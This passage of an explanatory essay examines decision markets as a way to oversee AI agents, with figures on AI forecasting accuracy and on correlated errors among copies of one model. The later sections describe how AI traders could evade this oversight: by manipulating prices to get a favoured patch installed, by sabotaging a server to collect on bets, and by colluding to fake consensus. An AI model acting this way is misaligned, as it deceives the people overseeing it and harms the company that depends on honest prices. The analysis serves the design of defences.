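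The backers of B are right, but they take much more risk. They receive $50 in 38% of decisions, and about once in 80 decisions the company installs B, the server goes down and they lose $950 of their $1,000. Christiano acknowledged that investing would be risky even for someone who knew exactly what would happen. He proposed running ordinary decision markets alongside the policy market to reduce the effect of luck on the tax, though they would not choose the action. He suspected the combination was provably optimal, but only sketched the idea.

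### Comparing the four schemes

The right scheme for a company depends mostly on what it can check. If it can measure results well and trusts one adviser's knowledge, an asymmetric score or a share contract is simple and always lets the company take the recommended action. Proxy forecasting is useful when a test is informative but the company can't wait for results. Backing policies with money makes sense only for decisions that come up often, because a few rounds of taxes are weak evidence of which backers were right.

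| Scheme | What the company must know | What it learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric score | Whether the chosen action succeeded | The best action and its chance of success, according to one expert | Traders steer the choice if the company uses the score in a market |
| Outcome shares | The value of the result, as a number | The best action and its expected value | Advisers favour actions that only look good on the company's measure |
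| Proxy forecasting | A private test or an agent's evidence, and how well it predicts success | Estimates for every action that the proxy might cover | Agents leave out whatever the proxy would miss |
| Backing policies | How far the result fell short of the best possible | How much money stands behind each action | Rich backers control the choice, and the company sometimes takes a worse action |

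## Thin markets and AI traders who make the same mistakes

Whichever scheme a company uses, it needs informed forecasters. In the running example, patch B's price rose from 0.20 to 0.75 only because one agent had studied the patch and had $116 to bet. A thin market, one with few traders, may have no such agent. AI traders are cheap enough to fill a thin market, but ten copies of one model may know little more than one copy does.

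### Why informed traders stay away

An offer to bet is evidence that the trader making it knows something the other trader doesn't. Suppose patch B is equally likely to be good or bad, and a contract pays $1 if it is good. Agent 1 has run a test that is right two times in three. Agent 2 has no information, so it values the contract at 50 cents. If agent 1 offers 55 cents, agent 2 should still refuse to sell. Agent 1 would make that offer only after a favourable test, when the contract is worth 67 cents, so agent 2 would lose 12 cents on average. Agent 2 should refuse anything below 67 cents, and agent 1 gains nothing by paying that much.

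The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this in 1982, known as the no-trade theorem. Suppose rational traders start with the same beliefs and have already shared out their risks as well as they can, and each then learns something in private. This private information alone can't lead them to make a bet that they all know is acceptable to everyone and that at least one of them strictly prefers to make.

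The proof is short for two traders who care only about average profit. It assumes that both know they are in a situation where both would accept the bet, that each knows the other knows this, and so on. Given any news consistent with these situations, each trader expects a gain of at least zero, so each trader's average gain over all of them is also at least zero. One trader's gain is the other's loss, so both averages must be zero.

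Real exchanges get around the theorem because many customers bet for fun, want insurance or overrate their judgement. A market in software patches has few customers like that. Alexander notes that prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because refunds are a nuisance and sports betting attracts more people. Copies of one AI model may trade even less with each other, since they start with nearly the same beliefs.

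Refunds also cut the reward for research. The agent that corrects B's price earns $70 on average if the company installs B, and nothing otherwise. Alexander paid $8 for a five-minute forecast from an AI system. At that price, studying B is worthwhile only if there is at least an 11% chance that the company will install it. The agent's stake is also locked up until the company decides. An exchange can ease this by letting traders use the same money in the markets for rival patches, since at most one of those bets will settle.

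When there are many options, each market gets few traders. A patch with ten yes-or-no settings comes in 1,024 versions, so 100 well-informed trades would leave more than 900 markets without a trade. Under the max rule, a version that nobody has examined can win because its opening price was too high.

### What a subsidy costs

The company can attract traders by subsidizing trades through an automated market maker. Suppose it opens the contract on B at 50 cents, with b = 100. After a favourable test, agent 1 buys until the price reaches 67 cents and makes $5.66 on average. The no-trade theorem doesn't apply because the company takes the other side of the bet even though it expects to lose.

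The company's loss has a limit. If the counts of all m contracts start at zero, the cost function starts at b ln m. By the time traders hold the quantities q, they have paid C(q) − b ln m. If outcome i happens, the company owes them qᵢ, so it loses

qᵢ − C(q) + b ln m

C(q) is always greater than qᵢ, because the sum inside its logarithm includes e^(qᵢ/b) and other positive terms. The loss therefore stays below b ln m, which is about $69 for two outcomes and b = 100. It approaches that limit as traders push the price of the actual outcome toward 1. If the opening prices are unequal, the limit is −b times the logarithm of the actual outcome's opening price. B's market in the running example opened at 0.20, so the company could lose up to $161 there if the patch succeeded.

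With the max rule and refunds, the company can lose money only on the action it takes. Opening 1,024 markets at 0.50 therefore costs at most $69, the same as opening one. But the traders as a group can't earn more than $69, which is less than 7 cents for each version they might examine.

The subsidy must also cover the cost of research. If agent 1's test costs $8, a reward of $5.66 is too small, and the company has to raise b to about 142 and accept a possible loss of $98. A larger b also makes prices harder to move. With b = 1,000, spending the $116 that moved patch B's price from 0.20 to 0.75 would move it only to 0.29. Hudson's zero-sum scoring allows no subsidy, so it has to attract forecasters some other way.

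### When a warning defeats itself

A subsidy doesn't help in a separate case that Othman and Sandholm raised, where the price changes the decision and nobody trades. Suppose the company has already installed patch A and runs a single market on whether the server will stay up. The price is 0.80, and if it drops at all, an engineer will review the patch. An agent finds a fault that lowers the chance of success to 0.60, but a review would fix it and bring the chance back to 0.80.

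If the agent sells the contract down to 0.60, the engineer repairs the fault and the agent loses about $9 on average. Smaller sales lose money too, so the agent does nothing, the price stays at 0.80, and the server keeps running with the fault. No price can be right here, just as no forecast was right for the hospital that gave extra care to patients with a high predicted risk. Raising b only increases the agent's loss.

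With separate conditional markets for "review" and "no review", the agent could give its warning without losing money, but it would make a profit only if the company sometimes skipped the review at random.

### How well AI systems forecast

AI forecasters make thin markets less of a problem because they cost little. According to Alexander, hiring a team of superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A subsidy too small to interest a person may pay for a few minutes of computing.

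They have also become accurate. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best language model on ForecastBench, a test of forecasts about real events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

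The forecasting site Metaculus found a similar narrowing in a tournament in early 2026. On 99 questions, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of ten leading bots by an average of 1.25 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In November 2026, Alexander wrote that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind.

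The ForecastBench result is open to two objections. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The second objection is that the benchmark gives AI systems the current market price on market questions. Dominus (2026) examined the results of 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat the price it had been given. This objection matters more for decision markets because a new market in software patches has no earlier price to copy.

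Access to evidence also affects how well AI traders forecast. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models only the wording of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On recent events, the four Claude models had average squared errors of 0.183 to 0.192. Always giving the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216, only slightly worse. The best AI forecasters also search for news and combine several models. In a patch market, the equivalent of news would be the code and the test logs.

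### Conditional questions and real money

There is much weaker evidence that AI systems do well on the conditional questions used in decision markets. In an earlier test, the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse on such questions. Alexander reports that the institute is preparing a new benchmark, with results due in a few months.

Lee and colleagues have already tested nine models with saved Freeciv games, in which they gave a civilisation 500 gold or switched its government to a republic. All nine models scored slightly above zero (0.013 to 0.062) on the summary measure, called the intervention gain. But when they examined Claude Opus 4.5 more closely, its average squared error rose from 0.169 on ordinary questions to 0.360 on questions about the switch to a republic, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The error was 0.165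 when they added conditional wording that changed nothing in the game, so the phrasing alone did not cause the increase. Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations, too small to settle the matter.

Rare disasters matter most in oversight and may be particularly hard to forecast. *Is Capability a Liability?* reports that more capable models make worse forecasts of quantities that grow explosively and may suddenly collapse. In one such analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, the model gave results far in the future only a 10% chance of falling below a given level, but about half of them did.

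Trading adds its own difficulties. *Prediction Arena* gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and each lost between 16% and 31%. On Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for bets, they lost only 1.1% on average over the last four weeks, though one never traded there. More research was not associated with better results. Four newer models traded imaginary money for only three days, which is too short to judge them.

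These losses are hard to reconcile with the huge profits that some founders of forecasting companies reported to Alexander, but the benchmark used general-purpose models with few added tools. To make money on a busy exchange, a trader also needs a forecast that beats the existing price by more than the cost of trading. In a subsidised market for a new patch, a trader only has to beat a crude opening price.

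### How many forecasters a crowd is worth

If AI traders are cheap, the company could run thousands of them. Extra traders improve the price only if their errors differ, so that some cancel out. Suppose each of N forecasters makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of

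(1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

The average of n independent forecasters would have an error variance of σ²/n. The two are equal when n is

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As the number of forecasters, N, grows, the effective number of forecasters approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.70, a crowd is equivalent to at most 1.43 independent forecasters, however large it is.

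| Correlation of errors | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 40 forecasters | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.43 |

Shared errors do more damage when there are many options, because the max rule tends to pick the most overrated one. Suppose ten patches all have a 0.75 chance of success, each trader's forecasts are typically off by 10 points, and the errors for different patches are unrelated. If the price is the average forecast of ten independent traders, the winning patch will be overpriced by about 5 points. If the traders' errors have a correlation of 0.70, that rises to about 13 points. Larger pricing errors also make it easier for an overrated patch to beat a better one.

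### Ten copies of one model

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation in markets of AI traders. Most of their markets had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The copies took turns trading with a logarithmic market maker (b = 100) over three rounds. Each began with $100 and kept its winnings over 50 questions.

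Each copy saw the current prices, picked an answer and stated its confidence. A fixed rule then set the copy's bet. If the confidence was higher than the answer's price, the copy bet a share of its money equal to the difference.

The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. On most questions, nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy on its own. That difference is within the margin of error, but the market clearly didn't improve accuracy by much. Accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% in markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies, and the effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

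With a betting rule like this, extra copies can make the price look more certain without adding any information. Suppose ten copies with the same information all pick the same answer with a confidence of 0.95, and the answer's price starts at 0.50. The first copy spends $45 and raises the price to 0.68. The second spends $27 and raises it to 0.76. After the tenth, the price is 0.90. The copies in the experiment usually stated a confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 but were right about 70% of the time.

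The experiment is a hard test for a market in some ways. TruthfulQA collects mistakes that models are likely to have learned from the same texts, so it may exaggerate the correlation. All the copies also saw the same question, so they had no private information for the market to combine. A company could give copies of one model different logs, tests or tools, and their errors might then overlap less.

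### Preference training and mixed crowds

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model to favour answers that people or other models rate more highly. They compared versions of the same models before and after direct preference optimization, a common form of this training.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
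|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Their explanation is that preference training concentrates a model's answers on the most preferred ones, so separate copies give the same answer more often. The Tulu results are better evidence for this than the Princeton results, because the Princeton model was close to guessing before the training, and random guesses are uncorrelated. Preference training is not the only cause, since a Llama model without it already had a correlation of 0.36.

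A company doesn't necessarily need models without preference training. The larger Tulu model became 10 points more accurate as its copies became more alike, and one accurate forecaster can be more useful than several poor ones with independent errors.

Mixing models helped more. Across four families of small models, the average correlation was 0.68 between two copies of the same model and 0.40 between two models from different families. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are worth about 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.4 at 0.68. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, which could be chance. Making some copies answer more randomly than others lowered the correlation by about as much but reduced accuracy by 4.4 points.

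Different models also seem to make similar errors when they forecast real events. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between their six models' squared errors on events after the models' training data ended, and 0.42 on earlier events. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event gives every sensible forecaster a large error. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that the models share a mistake a better forecaster would have avoided.

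In the Metaculus tournament, combining a few of the best bots improved on the best bot alone, but adding more bots made the results worse. The best bot alone scored 4.5 points below the professionals. Teams of the best two to ten bots scored about 2 points below them, and team size made little difference within that range. Larger teams did worse, including one with all 173 bots, probably because each added bot was a weaker forecaster. The builder of the best open-source bot, which came 11th, included xAI's Grok in the bot's group of models because Grok's errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other models.

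### Honest and adversarial traders

Begin and colleagues also told some of the copies to work out the right answer and bet against it. They compared these markets with a debate, in which the agents read each other's answers and then answered again. The table shows how often each method reached the right answer.

| Honest agents | Adversarial agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
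| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate was more accurate than the market when at least half of the agents were honest, and less accurate when most were adversarial. A likely reason is that false arguments in a debate can persuade honest agents, whereas adversaries in a market lose money on each question they get wrong and have less to bet on the next. Still, the markets with an adversarial majority were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One honest copy alone would have done better than any of the four markets.

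In a further test, Begin and colleagues programmed the adversaries to skip a bet whenever the price of the right answer was already above 0.65. The adversaries declined nearly half of their trades, and accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight adversaries and from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine. The researchers conclude that adversaries deter themselves, because overturning a high price is expensive. But these adversaries did not choose to hold back, and the rule kept them from attacking the prices that were most nearly right. An agent that gains more from a wrong decision than it loses on its bets would have no reason to follow such a rule.

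## Traders with a stake in which action is taken

The traders in the earlier sections wanted only to make money from their bets. In oversight, a trader may also care which action the company takes. Suppose the agent that wrote patch B trades in the market, and its developer receives $10,000 if the company installs B. An outside stake is a benefit like this one that doesn't come from the trades themselves. Another copy of the model that wrote B might also have an outside stake, as might a model whose training left it preferring the patch that gives it wider access to the server.

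### What it costs to move a price

Suppose both prices are right, at 0.80 for patch A and 0.75 for patch B, with b = 100. The developer's agent buys 29 success contracts on B for $22, which raises B's price just above A's, and the company installs B. The agent makes about $6 if the server stays up and loses $22 if it goes down, for an average loss of 74 cents.

Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, give the general formula. A trader who believes that the chance of success is q but moves the price to r loses, compared with an honest trade, an average of

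b [q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))]

Under the max rule with refunds, the agent can avoid even this loss by selling A down to just below 0.75 instead, because the company then installs B and refunds the trade.

Randomized execution, with payments divided as described earlier, closes this loophole. An agent that lies then loses least by moving both prices to the point halfway between them. The table shows the agent's average loss for three versions of patch B.

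| True chance of success with B | Raising B, with refunds | Lowering A, with refunds | Moving both, with a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | $0.74 | $0 | $0.36 |
| 0.50 | $22 | $0 | $10 |
| 0.10 | $115 | $0 | $55 |

With a 5% draw, the lie raises B's chance of being installed from 5% to 95%, which is worth $9,000 on average to the developer. The company could make lying more expensive by raising b, but for the lie to cost $9,000 instead of 36 cents, b would have to be about 2.5 million. The company could then lose $1.7 million in each market that opened at 0.50, even before dividing the payments.

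A trader loses the least money by lying when the two patches have similar outage risks. When the gap in risk doubles, the harm from choosing the wrong patch also doubles, but the cost of the lie roughly quadruples. A close call can still matter a great deal. If an outage costs the company $100,000 and patch B is five percentage points more likely than patch A to cause one, installing B instead of A costs the company $5,000 on average.

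### When honest information still gets through

These costs assume that nobody reacts to the agent's trades. Traders who know about its stake will distrust those trades, and Chen, Gao and colleagues show that the market can then still reach the right price.

In one model, two traders have private evidence about an event and trade one after the other in a logarithmic market. The first trader also benefits from a high final price. For example, a vaccine maker might bet on how severe the next flu season will be, while a health agency uses the final price to decide how much vaccine to order.

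In a simplified version with patch B, only the developer's agent has tested the patch. The chance of success is 2/3 if the test result is good and 1/3 if it is bad. The developer gains $60 if the final price is 0.67 rather than 0.33. If the second trader believed every report, the agent would report 0.67 even after a bad result, since this would lose it only $23 in the market.

An agent with a good result can prove it by overpaying. If it pushes the price to 0.83, it loses about $8 on average compared with an honest report. An agent with a bad result would lose $61 by doing the same, more than the $60 it could gain. The second trader can therefore infer that the result was good, so it lowers the price to 0.67 and earns the $8 that the agent gave up.

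This works if an agent with good news is willing to push the price at least as far as one with bad news. This condition always holds when the two traders' evidence is independent. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that every equilibrium loses some information if the condition fails.

The market also loses information when the second trader doesn't know whether the first has a stake. An honest trader with a good result and no stake moves the price to 0.67, and an agent with a bad result and a secret stake can do the same for $23. If half of all first traders secretly have the $60 stake and always move the price to 0.67, the second trader should set the price at only 0.56, even when the first trader's result really was good.

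A company can require developers to disclose their financial interests, but not a preference that a model acquired in training, because the developer may not know about it. Checking whether an agent overpays also won't reveal the preference if the trade costs the agent nothing. For example, an agent can promote action B by selling contracts on action A, and its trades on A are refunded if B is chosen.

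### Limiting trades or offsetting the stake

Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, consider a manipulator who wants the highest possible price and doesn't care about losing money. The example is a junior academic up for tenure who bets that their own paper will be widely cited.

If the other trader knows who the manipulator is, it ignores the manipulator's bets, so they matter only if they come last. If the other trader suspects nothing, the manipulator pretends to have the most favourable evidence possible, and the other trader believes it. If the other trader is unsure, the manipulator chooses at random among several very favourable claims, since always making the most extreme one could give it away.

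When nobody suspects manipulation, Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far a trader can move the price in one turn. A trader who moves it by less than the limit has reached the price it wants. A manipulator with an extreme claim will usually be the last to reach its price, so the market should stop once only one trader still wants to move the price by the full limit.

They simulated this with two to four traders. With small limits, the manipulator was usually last in more than 80% of cases. In the best cases, the price at the stopping point was ten times closer to the truth than the price after all trading ended. The method helped less when honest traders also had very favourable evidence, and very small limits sometimes made the price less accurate.

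The simulated manipulator did not adapt to the stopping rule, although it might have finished before the honest traders if it had made a more moderate claim. In the patch market, the developer's agent needs to move B by only five points, which it might do in a single turn. The rule could also silence an honest agent that has found a serious fault, because it too would still be pushing the price after everyone else had stopped.

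If the company knows the size of the stake, it can cancel the stake out. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier proposes paying a single expert an ordinary proper score minus what the expert gains from the decision. The developer's agent would have to pay $10,000 whenever the company installed B. If the company knows only that the stake is between $9,000 and $11,000, it can deduct the midpoint, and by Boutilier's theorem the agent can then gain at most $2,000 by lying.

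An expert who is free to refuse may want as much as $10,000 to take part, since the company might have chosen B without the expert's forecast. In a market, the next trader may also change the decision that the company meant to compensate for. If the stake is a model's preference rather than money, it is unclear what the company should deduct.

### Can a manipulator make prices more accurate?

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can make a market's price more accurate. In their model, the manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders are unsure of. The other traders correct for the bias they expect, so the average target has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the bias creates errors that informed traders can profit from. This gives traders a reason to gather more information, which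 can make the price more accurate on average than it would be without the manipulator.

*Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post that summarises the argument, warns against confusing the effects of manipulation before and after the fact. A manipulator's purchases distort the price if everyone else's trades stay the same, but the benefit comes from traders who expect manipulators and prepare for them.

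A thin market of AI agents meets only some of the argument's conditions. The company can announce that the developer's agents are trading, so the others will expect manipulation. But Huang and Shoham point out that the model assumes everyone knows the average target and how much it varies, which traders can't know if the stakes are hidden. They also say the result doesn't apply to market scoring rules, which automated market makers use.

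Informed traders must also be able to respond to a manipulator. AI agents can do this quickly because a company can run more of them whenever there is money to be made. But more copies of the same model don't help if they all miss the same fault, and they need enough money to outweigh the manipulator. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which simulates a wealthy, biased minority of traders, cites earlier evidence that well-funded traders can keep prices wrong for meaningful periods.

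Finally, traders must be able to profit from correcting the price, and under the max rule they can't profit from correcting an overpriced B. With a random draw, a trader earns 36 cents by correcting the cheapest lie about the two original patches, so no trader would spend $8 on a test to find it. Correcting the lie about a patch with a 0.10 chance of success earns $55, enough to pay for several tests. Informed traders are therefore much more likely to catch large lies than small ones.

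### Evidence from experiments

Small distortions can last a long time in real markets. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices on Manifold by five points, the amount patch B needs to overtake patch A. Prices moved back fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly, and the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results. They suggest that the distortions lasted because the prices still looked plausible after a five-point change.

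Laboratory results on manipulation are mixed. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders a stake in what observers would forecast after seeing the prices, and these traders tried to manipulate the prices. Teschner and colleagues cite one experiment in which manipulators failed to make prices less accurate and another in which they misled observers.

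The traders in Teschner and colleagues' urn experiment had no outside stake, so the lack of manipulation among paired traders doesn't show how a developer's agent would behave. The paper mentions that Gimpel and Teschner found manipulation in a separate experiment, where traders in a conditional market did have a stake in the decision.

The urn experiment also tested a random decision rule that was more likely to choose the urn with the higher price. Of the participants who traded alone, 112 faced the max rule and 134 faced the random rule. Where lying could be profitable, the random rule added 5.8 points to the combined pricing error, about as much as the max rule did. The decision maker chose the worse urn 40.2% of the time under the random rule, compared with 21.8% under the max rule.

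Teschner and colleagues conclude that randomness did more harm than good. However, they don't mention dividing payments by each urn's chance of being chosen, which a random rule needs to reward honesty. Their rule also picked the worse urn so often that it was far more random than the 5% draw in the patch example.

They also describe a case outside the laboratory, at the American Civics Exchange, a market in political outcomes. The exchange froze its prices once a month and awarded prizes based on them. In the first month, traders distorted the prices just before the freeze, when nobody had time to respond. The exchange then began freezing prices at a random, unannounced time.

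### MetaDAO

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, uses conditional markets to govern itself. According to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, for every major decision, traders bet on whether the proposal would raise or lower the price of META, the organisation's own token. Proposals have ranged from building a new product to destroying 99% of the treasury.

Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* describes the mechanism, a version of Hanson's exchange of tickets. A trader who deposits META and digital dollars receives a "pass" version and a "fail" version of each. A trader who likes the proposal can use pass dollars to buy pass META.

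In the best-known attempt at manipulation, Ben Hawkins, who worked for the Solana Foundation, proposed buying $50,000 worth of META from the treasury at below the market price. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* reports the founder's account that Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to get the proposal through, much of it on META in the pass market. Other traders quickly opposed him, and the proposal failed.

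This is some evidence that traders will defend a market against an obvious attack. But because the proposal failed, Hawkins would have got back any money he spent in the pass market, so he would have recovered most of the $250,000. He also had little to gain, only the discount on $50,000 worth of tokens. A manipulator with more at stake could have put up more money.

Other traders may also not bother opposing a proposal that looks certain to fail, because their bets against it would probably be void. *Votes as buy orders* notes that such proposals must therefore sometimes pass in equilibrium. One suggested remedy is to charge proposers 1% of the money they ask for, to keep hopeless proposals from reaching the market. Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?* says that running several proposals at once spreads traders' money more thinly.

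*DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024), an academic case study, concludes that the method suits MetaDAO's goal of raising its token's value but may not suit every organisation. A token price is easy to observe and hard to dispute, unlike much of what a company wants from an AI system.

### Why such markets may need a gatekeeper

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that markets like MetaDAO's aren't safe unless people screen the proposals. The proposer often has the largest stake in a proposal. If it passes, the proposer receives the whole benefit, while the cost is spread across all token holders. The proposer can therefore spend more on supporting the price than any single opponent would gain by correcting it.

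A proposer can also influence the options that traders compare. Traders can't price a proposal properly if it leaves out important terms or lets the proposer decide later what to deliver. A proposer who can harm the organisation may threaten to do so if the proposal is rejected, which makes rejection look worse. The prices may then be accurate and still lead the organisation to accept a bad deal.

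The post considers several partial remedies. Letting outsiders bet against a proposal without owning the token brings in more money to oppose it. Settling bets only when the decision is made at random reduces the bias from news that arrives during trading. To address the remaining problems, reviewers must reject vague, abusive or threatening proposals before trading begins. Those reviewers could approve their own harmful proposals and block other people's proposals, so the organisation removes some of the risk of market manipulation but has to trust a few people.

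A commenter thought that traders would protect the organisation without a gatekeeper. If one exploitative proposal passed, traders would expect more to follow, so they would value the token much less if it passed. A proposal that took 1–2% of the organisation's value might lower the pass price by 5–10%. The post's author replied that later proposals face the same test independently, so one success needn't lead to others. Some holders might also keep their tokens despite the lower value, leaving too few sellers to push the price down.

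For AI oversight, someone must therefore check an agent's proposal before other agents bet on it. The check could cover only whether the proposal is complete and free of threats, but it would still take some of the human attention the market was supposed to save.

### Traders who can change the outcome

So far, the traders could influence only which patch the company installs. An AI agent with access to the server can also influence whether the patch works. If the agent holds 100 contracts that pay $1 each after an outage, it can collect $100 by crashing the server. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) treats this as a separate problem from having a stake in the decision.

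Traders in ordinary prediction markets can also influence the outcomes they bet on. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who can bet on a vote and affect the result. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a company's internal market on whether a product will be released successfully may encourage sabotage. They look for payment rules under which no forecaster gains by acting against the interests of whoever runs the market.

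Such rules exist but can be expensive. In the worst case, with n forecasters, the company has to pay on the order of n times as much as it would without this protection. In the patch market, for example, suppose an agent finds a fault and sells B down from 0.75 to 0.60. If the company installs B anyway, the agent makes $47 after an outage and loses $22 if the server stays up, so an outage is worth $69 to it. The company can remove the temptation by promising the agent a $69 bonus if the server stays up. If ten agents might each make such a trade, the company has to promise all ten a bonus.

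Abram Demski, whose 2017 post on futarchy came up earlier, was particularly concerned about rare events. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if there is an outage costs 10 cents. Someone who can cause an outage can buy the contract and make 90 cents, a return of 900%. Someone who can prevent the outage can bet against it, but must pay 90 cents to make 10, a return of about 11%. Saboteurs therefore get a much better return than guards, and destruction is often already easier than protection.

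Demski's remedy changes how much money each side must put up. For a contract with price p, the exchange adds a reserve of

1 − 2p

to the purchase price and returns it after settlement, whatever happens. The buyer therefore pays p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − p. If the event happens, the buyer receives 1 + (1 − 2p) = 2 − 2p, which is exactly twice the payment. When p is above 0.50, the reserve is negative, which means that the exchange lends the buyer part of the price.

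| Bet, with an outage priced at 0.10 | Buyer pays now | If the bet wins | If the bet loses | Return for someone who can force a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | $0.90 | Receives $1.80 | Receives $0.80 | 100% |
| No outage | $0.10 | Receives $0.20 | Owes $0.80 | 100% |

Saboteurs and guards now get the same return at every price. The 80 cents that one side sets aside also covers the 80 cents the other side might fail to repay.

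The formula also gives honest forecasters a much lower return when they correctly predict a surprising event. And it changes only the return on each dollar invested. The saboteur still makes 90 cents per contract, and a lender may be willing to supply much of the reserve because the saboteur usually gets it back. An agent that can crash the server and has enough money can therefore profit almost as much as before, unless the company keeps the agents that trade on a patch away from the server that runs it.

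## Collusion among AI traders

A lone agent that distorts a price risks losing money to traders who correct it. This protection fails if the other traders prefer to leave the false price alone. Traders collude when they coordinate their bets or forecasts for their joint benefit at the company's expense. They may do so by explicit agreement, or only because they have learned that they earn more by holding back.

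### What the group earns together

If every trader in a subsidised market belongs to one group, the scores of the intermediate prices cancel, and the group's total pay is the improvement in the price of the action the company takes. If the group leaves that price at the true chance q and the market opened at r₀, the average total is

b [q ln(q/r₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r₀))]

This amount depends on how wrong the opening price was, not on how good the action is. The group therefore prefers the action whose opening price was most wrong.

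Suppose the markets for both patches open at 0.50 with b = 100, and the true chances of success are 0.80 for patch A and 0.10 for patch B. If the traders price both patches honestly, the company installs A and the group earns about $19. If they price B honestly but sell A down to just below 0.10, the company installs B and refunds the trades in A. The group then earns about $37, and the server has a 90% chance of going down.

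A single trader could try the same thing, but any other informed trader could then buy A until its price returned to 0.80 and make about $136, mostly at the expense of whoever sold it down. The group has an advantage because its members don't make that trade.

Randomized execution, with payments divided by each action's chance of being drawn, removes this motive. The group's average pay then equals the total improvement in both prices, whichever patch the company favours. That total is about $56 if both prices end at their true values. A group that includes every trader and wants only trading profit does best when the final prices reflect what it believes. It can't gain by bluffing either, because there are no other traders to mislead.

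### Profiting from disagreement

A group can also make a riskless profit when the company scores each forecaster separately. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* gives the example of two forecasters who believe an event's probability is 0.20 and 0.80, respectively. Under the quadratic rule with b = 1, their scores add up to 0.64 if they report honestly, whether or not the event happens. If both report 0.50 instead, their scores add up to 1.00. The gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so forecasters at 0.40 and 0.60 would gain a ninth as much.

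Zero-sum scoring doesn't prevent this when some forecasters are outside the group. If the same two forecasters belong to a panel of four, they gain 0.24 between them, and the other two lose the same amount. The forecasters don't need to know about the scheme. A firm that runs several agents could collect their forecasts, submit the average on behalf of each agent, pay each one what its own forecast would have earned, and keep the difference.

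The company then sees a consensus that doesn't exist. Under the quadratic rule, the average forecast stays the same, so this does no harm if the company uses only the average. It matters if the company acts on the highest forecast for each patch or treats disagreement as a reason to investigate.

In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden found payment rules that reward honesty and rule out guaranteed profits from collusion. But colluders may accept some risk, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) points out that under one of these rules, a group can still coordinate its reports so that every member expects to earn more.

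### When every forecaster is in the group

In a zero-sum market, the forecasters' payments always add up to zero, so if all of them collude, lying doesn't change their total pay. Any benefit they share from the wrong decision then makes the lie worthwhile for the group.

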